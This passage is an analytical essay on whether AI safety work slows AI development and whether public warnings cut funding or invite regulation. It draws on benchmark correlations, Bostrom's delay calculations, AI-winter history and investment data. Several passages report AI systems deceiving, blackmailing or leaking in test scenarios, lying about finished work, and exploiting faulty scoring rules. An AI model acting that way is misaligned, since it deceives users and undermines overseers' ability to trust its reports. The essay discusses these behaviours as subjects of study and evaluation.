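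Models that act as agents show no consistent pattern either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models). With 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. A trade-off between two safety tests also disappeared when the sample grew from 7 models to 18, which is a good reason to distrust small comparisons.

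*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models turn to dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, models that followed instructions better also planned long computer tasks more safely. However, that result leaves out tasks that the model failed to carry out, and the paper warns that capability alone doesn't ensure safety.

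### What follows if a safety score tracks capability

A developer can raise its score on some safety benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Desai and colleagues found that the only bias test in many recent commercial releases is accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ, and that this score correlates more closely with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias.

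A project that mainly improves general ability also adds little overhead in staff and computing to capability research, because the developer would have wanted the result anyway. Counting it as safety work makes safety seem to need fewer resources and less time than it does. Researchers who care about the problem such a project addresses might do better to leave it to ordinary progress and, as Ren and colleagues recommend, study faults that persist or grow as models improve. They also point out that improving some safety scores through capability need not reduce overall risk, because a model with fewer misconceptions may also know more about weapons.

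But correlations across models can't show what a particular safety method does. A method could make one model more truthful without changing its mathematics score, even though larger models are both more truthful and better at mathematics. Likewise, the negative correlation for flattery doesn't mean that training a model to flatter less makes it less capable. To measure a method's effect, researchers have to test the same model before and after training, as the studies of the safety tax did.

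### The competitive-edge argument

*Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an essay AE Studio wrote soon after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, argues that alignment research is likely to be key to staying competitive. AE Studio sells software and AI development services and also does alignment research. The essay asks governments to fund neglected alignment research, so the company has a financial interest in the argument.

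AE Studio compares alignment to solar power, which cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and less than $0.30 when the essay was written. Companies and cities that cared little about the climate switched to clean power when it became cheaper. AE Studio expects alignment to follow the same course. It says RLHF already has, and that nearly all leading developers use it because they would fall behind without it.

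The essay also lists ten papers as evidence that safety methods improve performance. At least four are about getting more right answers in mathematics, common-sense reasoning or planning. In one, models trained to criticise wrong solutions reasoned better than models trained to imitate correct ones. An AI company would want that result even if nobody worried about safety. Another paper proposes a way to reduce the ability lost through RLHF, which implies that RLHF does cause some loss.

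A better case is Aligner, a small model that corrects a larger model's answers and reportedly makes those answers more helpful, honest and harmless at once. AE Studio admits that not every method will bring enough benefit to make up for the resources it takes. One reader asked whether a government could tell real safety work from capability work relabelled to win a subsidy. The safetywashing results suggest that it often could not do so with the usual tests.

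### Whether customers reward reliable models

A simpler argument is that customers prefer a model that follows instructions and tells the truth about its work, so competition should push developers to provide one. Rinehart (2026) says in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. He cites Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model in realistic situations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. A second model then scores the behaviour. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says Petri gives staff "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a number they can keep improving.

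Misbehaviour scores fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made progress. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether". That exception would be surprising if customers were forcing every developer to improve. Falling scores may also partly reflect training aimed at the test. Rinehart doesn't present sales figures or customer surveys, and he acknowledges that the trend may not continue. Months later, OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive than its predecessor.

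OpenAI's decision not to release that model is some evidence for his view, since Altman said the model would not have been good for users. But customers notice only some faults. A company will complain if its coding agent lies about finishing a job, but few customers would learn that a model gives useful advice on biological weapons. Customer demand therefore encourages reliability in everyday work much more than protection against rare disasters, whose victims may not be customers.

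Stronger evidence would come from a developer that offered customers two versions of one model, differing only in safety training, and published which they chose and what they paid. Without such comparisons, the wide adoption of RLHF is the best support for both arguments. It shows that a safety method can become a commercial necessity, but the claim that other safety methods will follow is still mostly a hope.

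### The climber argument

Some critics agree that safety work helps developers build more powerful AI and conclude that this makes it dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but can't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. For AI, the premises are:

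1. A serious failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

*Conclusion:* people should not do AI safety work.

The philosophers present this as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion. The overhead objection doesn't resolve the puzzle, because safety work could slow AI down and still make the first failure worse. Suppose AI gains 10 units of power a year and fails after two years, when it has 20 units. If safety work cuts the gain to 5 units a year but AI fails after five years instead, it has 25 units when it fails.

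The best reply is to reject the first premise. If failure is certain, only its severity matters, but otherwise its probability matters too. Suppose AI without safety work is certain to fail and cause 10 units of damage. If safety work lowers the chance of failure to 20% but raises the damage from a failure to 40 units, the expected damage falls from 10 units to 8.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve enough. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect control becomes steadily harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched, a temporary lapse could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to expect some risk every year, and if that risk stayed constant, a disaster would become almost certain over a long enough period. But if the risk starts at 10% a year and halves every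 year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is only about 19%. People could also stop making AI more powerful, which Cappelen and colleagues list among the replies that need more study.

The third premise also fails for some safety work. A test that leads a company to cancel a model may keep AI less powerful, which is more like talking the climber down than handing her chalk. Some protections also reduce the damage. The philosophers grant that fixed handles on the cliff could be worthwhile even if they led the climber to fall from higher up, because she could grab them on the way down.

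People can also learn from smaller accidents before the first disaster, which offers another way to avoid the argument's conclusion. The July attack on Hugging Face was far less serious than what the philosophers count as a failure, but OpenAI greatly extended its monitoring afterwards. The argument is most convincing against safety work that hides a model's faults and encourages developers to give it more power.

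### Safety methods that only careful developers adopt

A related argument accepts that safety methods work but predicts that the wrong companies will ignore them:

1. Developers with more capable models improve them faster, because they attract more investment and can use the models in their own research.
2. Careful developers progress more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
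4. Without regulation, careful developers adopt new safety methods and reckless ones don't.

*Conclusion:* without regulation, more safety research makes it likelier that a reckless developer takes the lead.

In the race model, the leading team is more careful than the other team and still wins, but only because it never adopts more safety than its lead allows. The uneven-adoption argument is about companies that exceed that limit out of principle. It also adds a feedback loop in which a small lead grows.

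The fourth premise is false for methods that developers benefit from adopting. Even reckless developers want a model that follows instructions, and nearly all leading developers adopted RLHF without any law requiring it. The second premise is weak for light safeguards, since filters that add about 1% to a product's computing will hardly determine which company leads. The argument is stronger when a method causes long or repeated delays. Only some companies will accept such delays voluntarily, and if AI speeds up research, those companies may never catch up.

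Even then, doing less safety research is a poor remedy. A regulator can't require a method that nobody has invented, and research that makes safeguards cheaper gives reluctant companies less reason to refuse them. The argument better supports pairing research with rules that bind every frontier developer, and spending some of the money and talent on getting those rules passed.

### Which safety work speeds development and which slows it

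Safety work is most likely to speed development when it fixes faults that also make a model less useful. Examples include training a model to follow instructions, report its work honestly and check its own reasoning. Repairing broken training tasks is probably another, because a model that learns to exploit a faulty scoring rule isn't learning the intended skill. Anthropic's month-long freeze shows that such repairs can still delay development at first.

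Holding back a finished model, pausing a training run and waiting before using a new model for research all slow development. Heavy monitoring of training also slows it, because it uses computing power. Developers may recover some of the time if these measures prevent a serious incident, but they can't count on it.

Much other safety work has little effect on the pace of research. Light filters run mainly on customers' traffic. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons doesn't improve its ordinary work but, if done well, doesn't harm it much either. Customers will seldom pay extra for this kind of protection, but developers can't plausibly claim that it would make them lose the race.

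## Whether slower progress is a loss

The last premise of the overhead argument is that slower progress is worse than faster progress. A delay matters to the public mainly when it holds back the whole field and not just one developer.

### The case for speed

Many people would like AI to arrive sooner because of what it could do for medicine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make AI risk a serious subject, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues for moving fairly quickly. About 170,000 people die every day. He expects that a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, could cure diseases and reverse ageing if its makers kept it under control. He compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

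Others make the same argument about more ordinary AI. Mark Zuckerberg has said that people who argue against AI are arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, complained that gloomy predictions leave out the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes both men in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019).

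Delay also postpones economic growth, which can make people safer as well as richer. Bostrom cites a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner of a dangerous period when a society is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. Faster growth shortens this period, so it can improve the odds of long-run survival even if it adds danger at first.

Finally, Bostrom worries that a pause would move work to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative states or secret programmes. AI might then arrive later and still be more dangerous.

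### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom had considered the cost of delay on a much larger scale in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and assumed that each could support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could hasten or delay settlement by only years or decades, whereas extinction would lose that entire future. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 1% of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore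 accept almost any realistic delay that makes extinction even slightly less likely.

The answer changes for someone who holds a *person-affecting* view and gives no weight to creating extra people. People now alive may die of old age while they wait for safer AI. Even in 2003, Bostrom thought that someone with this view should put more emphasis on speed and weigh deaths from old age against the risk of catastrophe.

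### A break-even point for people now alive

Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023, since updated) puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million and the world's population at about 8.2 billion. That is a death rate of 0.77%, which agrees with the 7.67 deaths per thousand in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate*.

Suppose a successful AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, and a failed one would kill everybody. Waiting a year would then result in 63 million deaths that a successful AI would have prevented. Lowering the chance of failure by one percentage point would save about 82 million lives on average. For people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.77 percentage points.

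The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of those who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Let *d* be the yearly death rate, *p* the chance of catastrophe without the delay and *c* the number of points by which the delay lowers it. Without the delay, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − *p*. With it, the share is (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *c*). The delay is worthwhile if:

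*c* > *d*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*)

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a one-year delay has to lower it by at least 0.70 percentage points, or 7% of the risk, to be worthwhile. If the chance is 1%, the delay has to lower it by at least 0.77 points, or about three-quarters of the risk, which is much harder. People with the same ethical views may therefore disagree about delay because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

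Shorter delays need a much smaller reduction in risk to justify them. If Anthropic's six-week postponement delayed the whole field by six weeks, it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points to be justified. Nobody can measure such a small change, but it is a modest requirement for anyone who thinks the risk is several percent.

The break-even point also varies from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has a less than 0.1% chance of dying within a year, so a year's wait is worthwhile even if it makes AI only a little safer. For someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the wait has to lower the risk from AI by about ten percentage points. Bostrom notes that the old and the ill have the most to gain from faster progress.

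### Bostrom's 2026 calculation

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if the launch succeeded, because everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below 97%.

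That startling number depends on there being no third option. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety work reduces the risk, he gets this formula for the best delay in years:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If safety work removes a share *g* of the remaining risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). A negative answer means that people should launch at once. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

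| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime if safety work progresses very slowly, and only a short wait is needed if it progresses very quickly.

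The table makes delay look worse than it is. Bostrom sets the death rate before launch at 2.5% a year to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But most deaths come in old age, so this rate is more than three times too high for the first years of waiting. With the actual rate of 0.77%, a starting risk of 20% and a tenth of the risk removed each year, his formula gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true best delay would be a little shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, by his own values, his case for haste is much weaker than it appears.

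He advises moving quickly until a system is ready to become superintelligent, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects a month of safety work to achieve more during that pause than it would earlier, because researchers can study the system itself. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead this way, because the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

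Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* under a headline that leaves out this caveat: "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

### Changing the assumptions

The simple example assumes that the benefits of AI are huge and certain, that developers use the delay to reduce the risk, and that only people alive today count. The table gives rough break-even points for a year's delay when the first or last assumption changes.

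| Assumption | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|
| A successful AI prevents all deaths | 0.77 points |
| It has only a 50% chance of doing so | 0.38 points |
| It gives those it saves 20 more years, and a catastrophe takes 60 years from everyone | 0.26 points |
| It saves no lives but makes the next 40 years 10% better for everyone | 0.23 points |
| A million years of future generations also count | 0.0001 points |
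| Future generations count, but other dangers that AI would remove carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 0.1 points |

People lose less by waiting if the benefits of superintelligence are smaller or less certain, or if ageing can be slowed without it. Bostrom gives the example of people learning that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they would face over ten years today. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* criticised him for not estimating how likely such medical advances are. Another commenter pointed out that a badly controlled AI could leave many people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If a delay also makes that less likely, the case for waiting is stronger.

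A year's delay is useful only if developers spend it making AI safer. Suppose it lets a careful developer cut its risk from 10% to 8%, well over the reduction needed to break even. If there is a 30% chance that a careless rival with a 20% risk launches first, the average risk rises to 11.6%. Even if the rival is no faster than the careful developer, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 11%. This is another reason to prefer rules that bind every developer. Bostrom also shows that a fixed delay is worse than one that depends on test results, because developers can stop waiting when the tests go well and keep working when they don't.

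Future generations make the largest difference to whether slower progress is a loss. Delay is still risky when they are counted, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the one-time risk of launching AI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. He also concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than that, so they may launch before it is in everyone's interest.

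Some advocates of faster progress reject calculations about the distant future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that only short-term consequences are reasonably predictable, so it is wrong to impose concrete harm on people today for speculative benefits that would take billions of years to arrive in full. This is a reasonable objection to basing the case for delay entirely on the 10-million-year figure. But an AI catastrophe would also kill people alive today, and if the risk is several percent, their interests alone can justify a delay.

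The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving future generations out. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that many existing people, including himself, care about what happens after their deaths. He also doubts that most people would risk everyone's life for a chance to live to 1,000, and he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence. He cites no survey to support his doubt, but the point about consent does not depend on one. A patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon has calculated the odds correctly, but people could not opt out of the risks of a superintelligence. Bostrom replied to similar criticism on LessWrong that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks its implications are worth working out.

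### When accidents slow a field

The calculations so far have treated safety work as the cause of delay. Russell argues that neglecting safety can delay the benefits for longer, or lose them altogether. His example is nuclear power. He says the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 severely curtailed its growth. By his figures, the world added about a tenth as much net new capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as in the years just before Chernobyl.

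Over 20 years at a tenth of its old pace, the industry did only two years' worth of building, so it lost 18 years. If a serious accident set AI back by the same amount, a year spent on safety would save time on average as long as it lowered the chance of the accident by more than one in 18, or about 5.6 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm to the accident's victims.

But some of the fall would have happened without any accident. Reactors take years to plan and build, so those that opened just before Chernobyl mostly came from orders placed in the 1970s. American utilities were already cancelling orders before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs had risen. Italy supports Russell's argument more clearly, since its voters turned against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl, and the country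 had abandoned it by 1990.

Supporters of nuclear power also blame overly strict rules, which made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Where coal plants supplied the electricity instead, their smoke killed people too. Overreacting to an accident can do similar harm. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that when Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima, higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that this killed more people than the accident itself.

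This history supports preventing accidents, but it doesn't support every safety rule. Bostrom warns that a campaign for a pause could produce "safety theater", meaning paperwork that slows useful products without making anyone safer. Not every accident holds a field back for decades, either. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks and still released Astra in September.

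## The argument that warnings endanger funding and invite regulation

Bostrom's worry about safety theater overlaps with the second objection, that people who fear AI should keep their fears to themselves. Those who make this objection predict that warnings will lead to budget cuts and restrictive rules. Many of them have an AI winter in mind, so past winters are a good place to start testing the argument.

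### What caused the AI winters

The first AI winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980, and the second from 1987 through much of the 1990s. In the 1960s, the US military's research agency, now called DARPA, gave leading AI researchers millions of dollars with few conditions, and the researchers promised a great deal in return. In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a review by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at most of the country's universities.

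In 1974 DARPA also lost patience and cancelled a contract with Carnegie Mellon University worth $3 million a year. The agency had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, but the university's team built one that recognised words only in a particular order.

Disappointment was only one cause of the cuts. The Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law, had already required DARPA to fund research with a military purpose instead of open-ended science. The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the field as a whole had an AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of a leading society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978, so the cuts may have hurt a few large laboratories much more than everyone else.

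Some researchers foresaw the second AI winter. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion at a 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, feared that expectations of AI had risen too high. He described a worst case, which some people were already calling the "AI Winter", in which driverless military vehicles would fail, start-ups would close, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to get money.

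His colleague Roger Schank explained how the money might disappear. Big companies were setting up AI groups faster than they could find trained people. When those groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. Schank thought the opinions of the press and the general public about AI made no difference, because the government listened to big business. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was less worried and expected government funding to continue.

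Three years later, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed because ordinary workstations had become just as good and were much cheaper. In 1988, DARPA's main AI programme cancelled new spending on AI. Many companies abandoned their expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions, because they were expensive to maintain and made absurd mistakes when given unusual cases.

Funders withdrew in both AI winters because the technology did too little, not because they thought it was dangerous. *AI Perception vs Reality*, a chapter led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks in a 2025 AAAI report, also attributes the winters to hype. *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble* (Atkinson, 2026) describes a "Trough of Disillusionment" that comes when early expectations don't materialise. Atkinson might have been expected to blame fear, because he runs the Information Technology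 and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that has attacked warnings about AI for a decade.

Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, told the 1984 panel that the public's fears about AI were as strong as the inflated hopes. He said people worried about surveillance, losing their jobs and becoming cogs in a machine. He advised researchers to speak publicly about these fears and "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He thought reporters wouldn't have to strain for alarming headlines if researchers had something substantive to say.

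The history does support the narrower objection that warning of imminent superhuman AI raises expectations, and so adds to the disappointment if the AI doesn't arrive. But this is a reason to be honest about how uncertain the dates are, and it applies at least as much to a company that promises investors superhuman AI by a certain year.

### From fear of hype to fear of alarm

By 2009, some leading researchers were more concerned about public anxiety. AAAI set up a panel to study the long-term future of AI and asked it to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was sceptical that AI would start designing ever smarter successors in an "intelligence explosion", or that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. One of the panel's groups suggested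 promoting AI's benefits and telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and why scientists felt comfortable.

The panel planned to reassure people, not to keep quiet about the risks, and its summary doesn't mention protecting anyone's funding. The panel also wanted more research on checking how complex systems behave, and it warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI in malicious software. But it was premature to plan a campaign about the low likelihood of an intelligence explosion. Some panellists thought the idea still needed a proper definition, and nobody had yet done the technical work that Horvitz and Selman expected would clarify how likely one was.

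Senior researchers raised the worry about funding more openly in 2016, when they contacted Yampolskiy and his co-author about their paper on malevolent AI. That September, a panel of 17 experts published the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The study grew out of the 2009 panel, and Oren Etzioni served on both panels. The experts found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They warned that a society that approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion would make mistakes that "slow AI's development or drive it underground", which would hold back work on making AI safe.

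This is a better argument than one about funding alone, because it appeals to something that people who worry about AI also want. Developers did become more secretive in the following years. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. Competition would have been a reason for secrecy even without public fear, so fear explains at most part of the change.

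Later developments also undercut the experts' reassurance. They saw no sign of general-purpose AI and thought that each application would need years of specialised research. Four years later, GPT-3 could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples. Russell says they gave no evidence for their claim that superhuman robots are probably not even possible. He suspects tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against what feels like an attack. The experts may simply have been wrong, but if everyone else had kept quiet, the public would have heard only their forecast.

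ITIF (2015) made the case more aggressively by nominating "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, alongside campaigners for a ban on killer robots and states that restricted automatic licence plate readers. The alarmists won with 27% of a public vote. In announcing the result, ITIF (2016) argued that panic could discourage public and private investment. Atkinson added that doomsday scenarios scare policymakers and the public, which would probably erode support for research. The announcement doesn't name any investor or agency that had cut its spending.

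ITIF's *It's Going to Kill Us and Other Myths* (2016) also attacked warnings about job losses, privacy and biased algorithms. It claimed there was "a real risk" that policymakers would hold AI back, causing enormous losses of income and slower medical progress. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* replied that an honest critic would point out errors instead of insulting people. It asked whether supporters of the treaties against nuclear proliferation and ozone-destroying chemicals were Luddites too.

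Naudé (2019), in *AI's current hype and hysteria could set the technology back by decades*, fears that exaggeration by both optimists and pessimists could lead to stifling regulation, loss of trust in research and another AI winter. But he says a winter follows "a period of disappointment", so his account gives a clearer reason to worry about hype than about hysteria.

### Scepticism as a political tool

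Yampolskiy took his point about the field's reputation from Seth Baum, who researches catastrophic risks. In 2018, Baum analysed how people might use scepticism about superintelligence for political ends. He calls scepticism *politicized* when someone expresses it publicly for a purpose other than improving understanding of the subject.

Some people promote doubt to protect profits, as tobacco companies did from the 1950s when they disputed the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. Others do it to protect their field's reputation and funding, which Baum thinks is less common and less well documented. He saw hints of this in AI, where researchers had learned from the AI winters to fear grand predictions. But he expected the motive to be weaker in a boom, when AI researchers had no trouble finding jobs. He also found nothing on the scale of the tobacco campaign. In one survey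 of 45 projects that aimed to build general AI, only two dismissed concerns about risk.

Baum's definition depends on a speaker's purpose, which outsiders can rarely observe. In 2009, panellists who sincerely believed AI was safe would have recommended the same outreach as panellists who wanted to protect their grants. Baum doesn't assume that politicized scepticism is false or harmful. Such scepticism could prevent a mistake if AI turned out to be safe or if the proposed rules did more harm than good.

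He also argues that silence is more dangerous with AI than it was with tobacco. Doctors outside the tobacco industry could study smokers, but many of the people who best understand AI also build it, so if they keep quiet, the public has few other experts to ask.

### Funding before and after the warnings

Public warnings about AI came in three main waves. The first, in 2014 and 2015, included Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and an open letter from researchers on making AI safe and beneficial. The second, in 2023, included a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In the third, in 2026, employees and chief executives of AI companies called for pacing.

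Funding didn't collapse after the first wave of warnings. Stanford University's *AI Index* puts companies' worldwide investment in AI at $252.3 billion in 2024, more than 13 times the 2014 figure. Some of the new money came from people who gave the warnings. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion from himself and others. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* suggests that Bostrom and his allies brought attention and money into the field, and gives the then-new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence as an example. But that centre studies AI's effects on society, so it is better evidence that they brought money to research on risk than to AI in general.

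The evidence from the second wave is less straightforward. The *AI Index*'s 2024 edition reports that total corporate investment in AI fell by about a fifth in 2023, but it had also fallen in 2022, before the letters. Investment in generative AI, which writes text and makes images and had prompted the warnings, grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. That autumn, Amazon and Google agreed to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic, although its chief executive had signed the statement about extinction.

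ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) complained that the statement was certain to "trouble the public, and cast doubt over America's technological future". On the day the statement appeared, the chipmaker Nvidia's market value briefly passed $1 trillion for the first time. Nvidia had just forecast much higher sales, so the rise doesn't show that investors ignored the statement, but any effect it had on them was smaller than the forecast's. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) reports that Nvidia's share price rose 16-fold between October 2022 and October 2025. That period starts just before the release of ChatGPT, which is a more obvious cause of the rise than warnings about risk.

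It is too early to judge the third wave, because full-year investment figures for 2026 aren't available. But Anthropic filed its stock-market prospectus the month after its chief executive called for slower progress, so the company evidently didn't think his warning had ruined its chances with investors.

The senior researchers of 2016 were worried more about public grants, which many academics depend on, than about company investment. Those grants didn't stop immediately either. In May 2023, between the letter and the statement, the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes.

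The strong claim, that warnings make funding collapse, is therefore false for the first two waves. The weaker claim, that funding would have grown even faster without them, is much harder to test, because the actual growth is consistent with warnings having either reduced or increased investment. Investment grew thirteenfold over ten years, or about 29% a year. If it would have grown by 35% a year without the warnings, it would have reached 20 times its original level, and the warnings reduced 2024 investment by about a third. If it would have grown by only 25% a year, it would have reached about nine times its original level, and the warnings increased 2024 investment by about 40%.

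### Whether warnings brought rules

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, often the first example given of restrictive regulation, in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023. The proposal dealt mainly with uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those that might pose "systemic risk". The 2023 warnings may have influenced that addition, but ChatGPT's sudden popularity would also explain it.

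The connection is clearer in California. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored a 2024 bill called SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which applies from 2027.

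Some AI laws address ordinary harms that would have concerned lawmakers even if nobody had ever mentioned human extinction. Illinois, for example, passed a law in 2024 against discriminatory uses of AI in employment and another in 2025 against AI therapy.

Warnings can therefore lead to rules, as supporters of silence predict, but the resulting rules are much milder than some campaigners wanted. Techdirt's *2024*, a critic's review of that year's debate, lists proposals for a 20-year pause, a ban on releasing advanced models openly and jail sentences for people who release models without proving them safe. None became law in the United States or the EU.

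Techdirt argues that the panic led to a backlash. Howard similarly argues in *Apocalyptomania* that Musk's alarmism makes prudent regulation harder. If they are right, loud warnings could leave a country with fewer rules, the opposite of what ITIF predicts. The record in Washington fits both views. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. After the warnings of 2026, Trump obtained a voluntary accord with no penalties.

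### Whether those rules slowed research

A rule harms research only if it changes what researchers do. California's law mostly requires large developers to write down and publish what they already claim to be doing, which takes some staff time but doesn't stop a training run. The law took effect during a year when, METR estimates, Anthropic roughly doubled its speed, so any slowdown was too small to prevent that. New York's law hasn't taken effect yet, so it can't have caused much delay, though companies may have begun preparing for it.

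The long interruptions of 2026 had other causes. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed them to security weaknesses, incidents and faults in their models. If anything, the threat of another incident disrupted their training much more than the duty to report one.

Stricter rules could reduce investment. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. They found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones. The comparison with the United States helps separate the law's effect from worldwide changes in the market.

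The AI Act would be difficult to study in the same way. Most frontier developers are American and sell their models in Europe, so the Act affects companies on both sides of the comparison. A researcher might instead compare projects just above and just below the computing threshold at which stricter duties begin. But a developer could stay below the threshold by training more efficiently, so fewer models above it wouldn't necessarily mean less progress.

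### How warnings affect public opinion

Americans became more worried about AI around the time of the 2023 warnings. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed almost level, at 50% in 2025. While concern was rising, ChatGPT also reached tens of millions of people, many of whom were seeing for the first time what a language model could do. The surveys don't show how much of the rise was due to the warnings and how much was due to ChatGPT.

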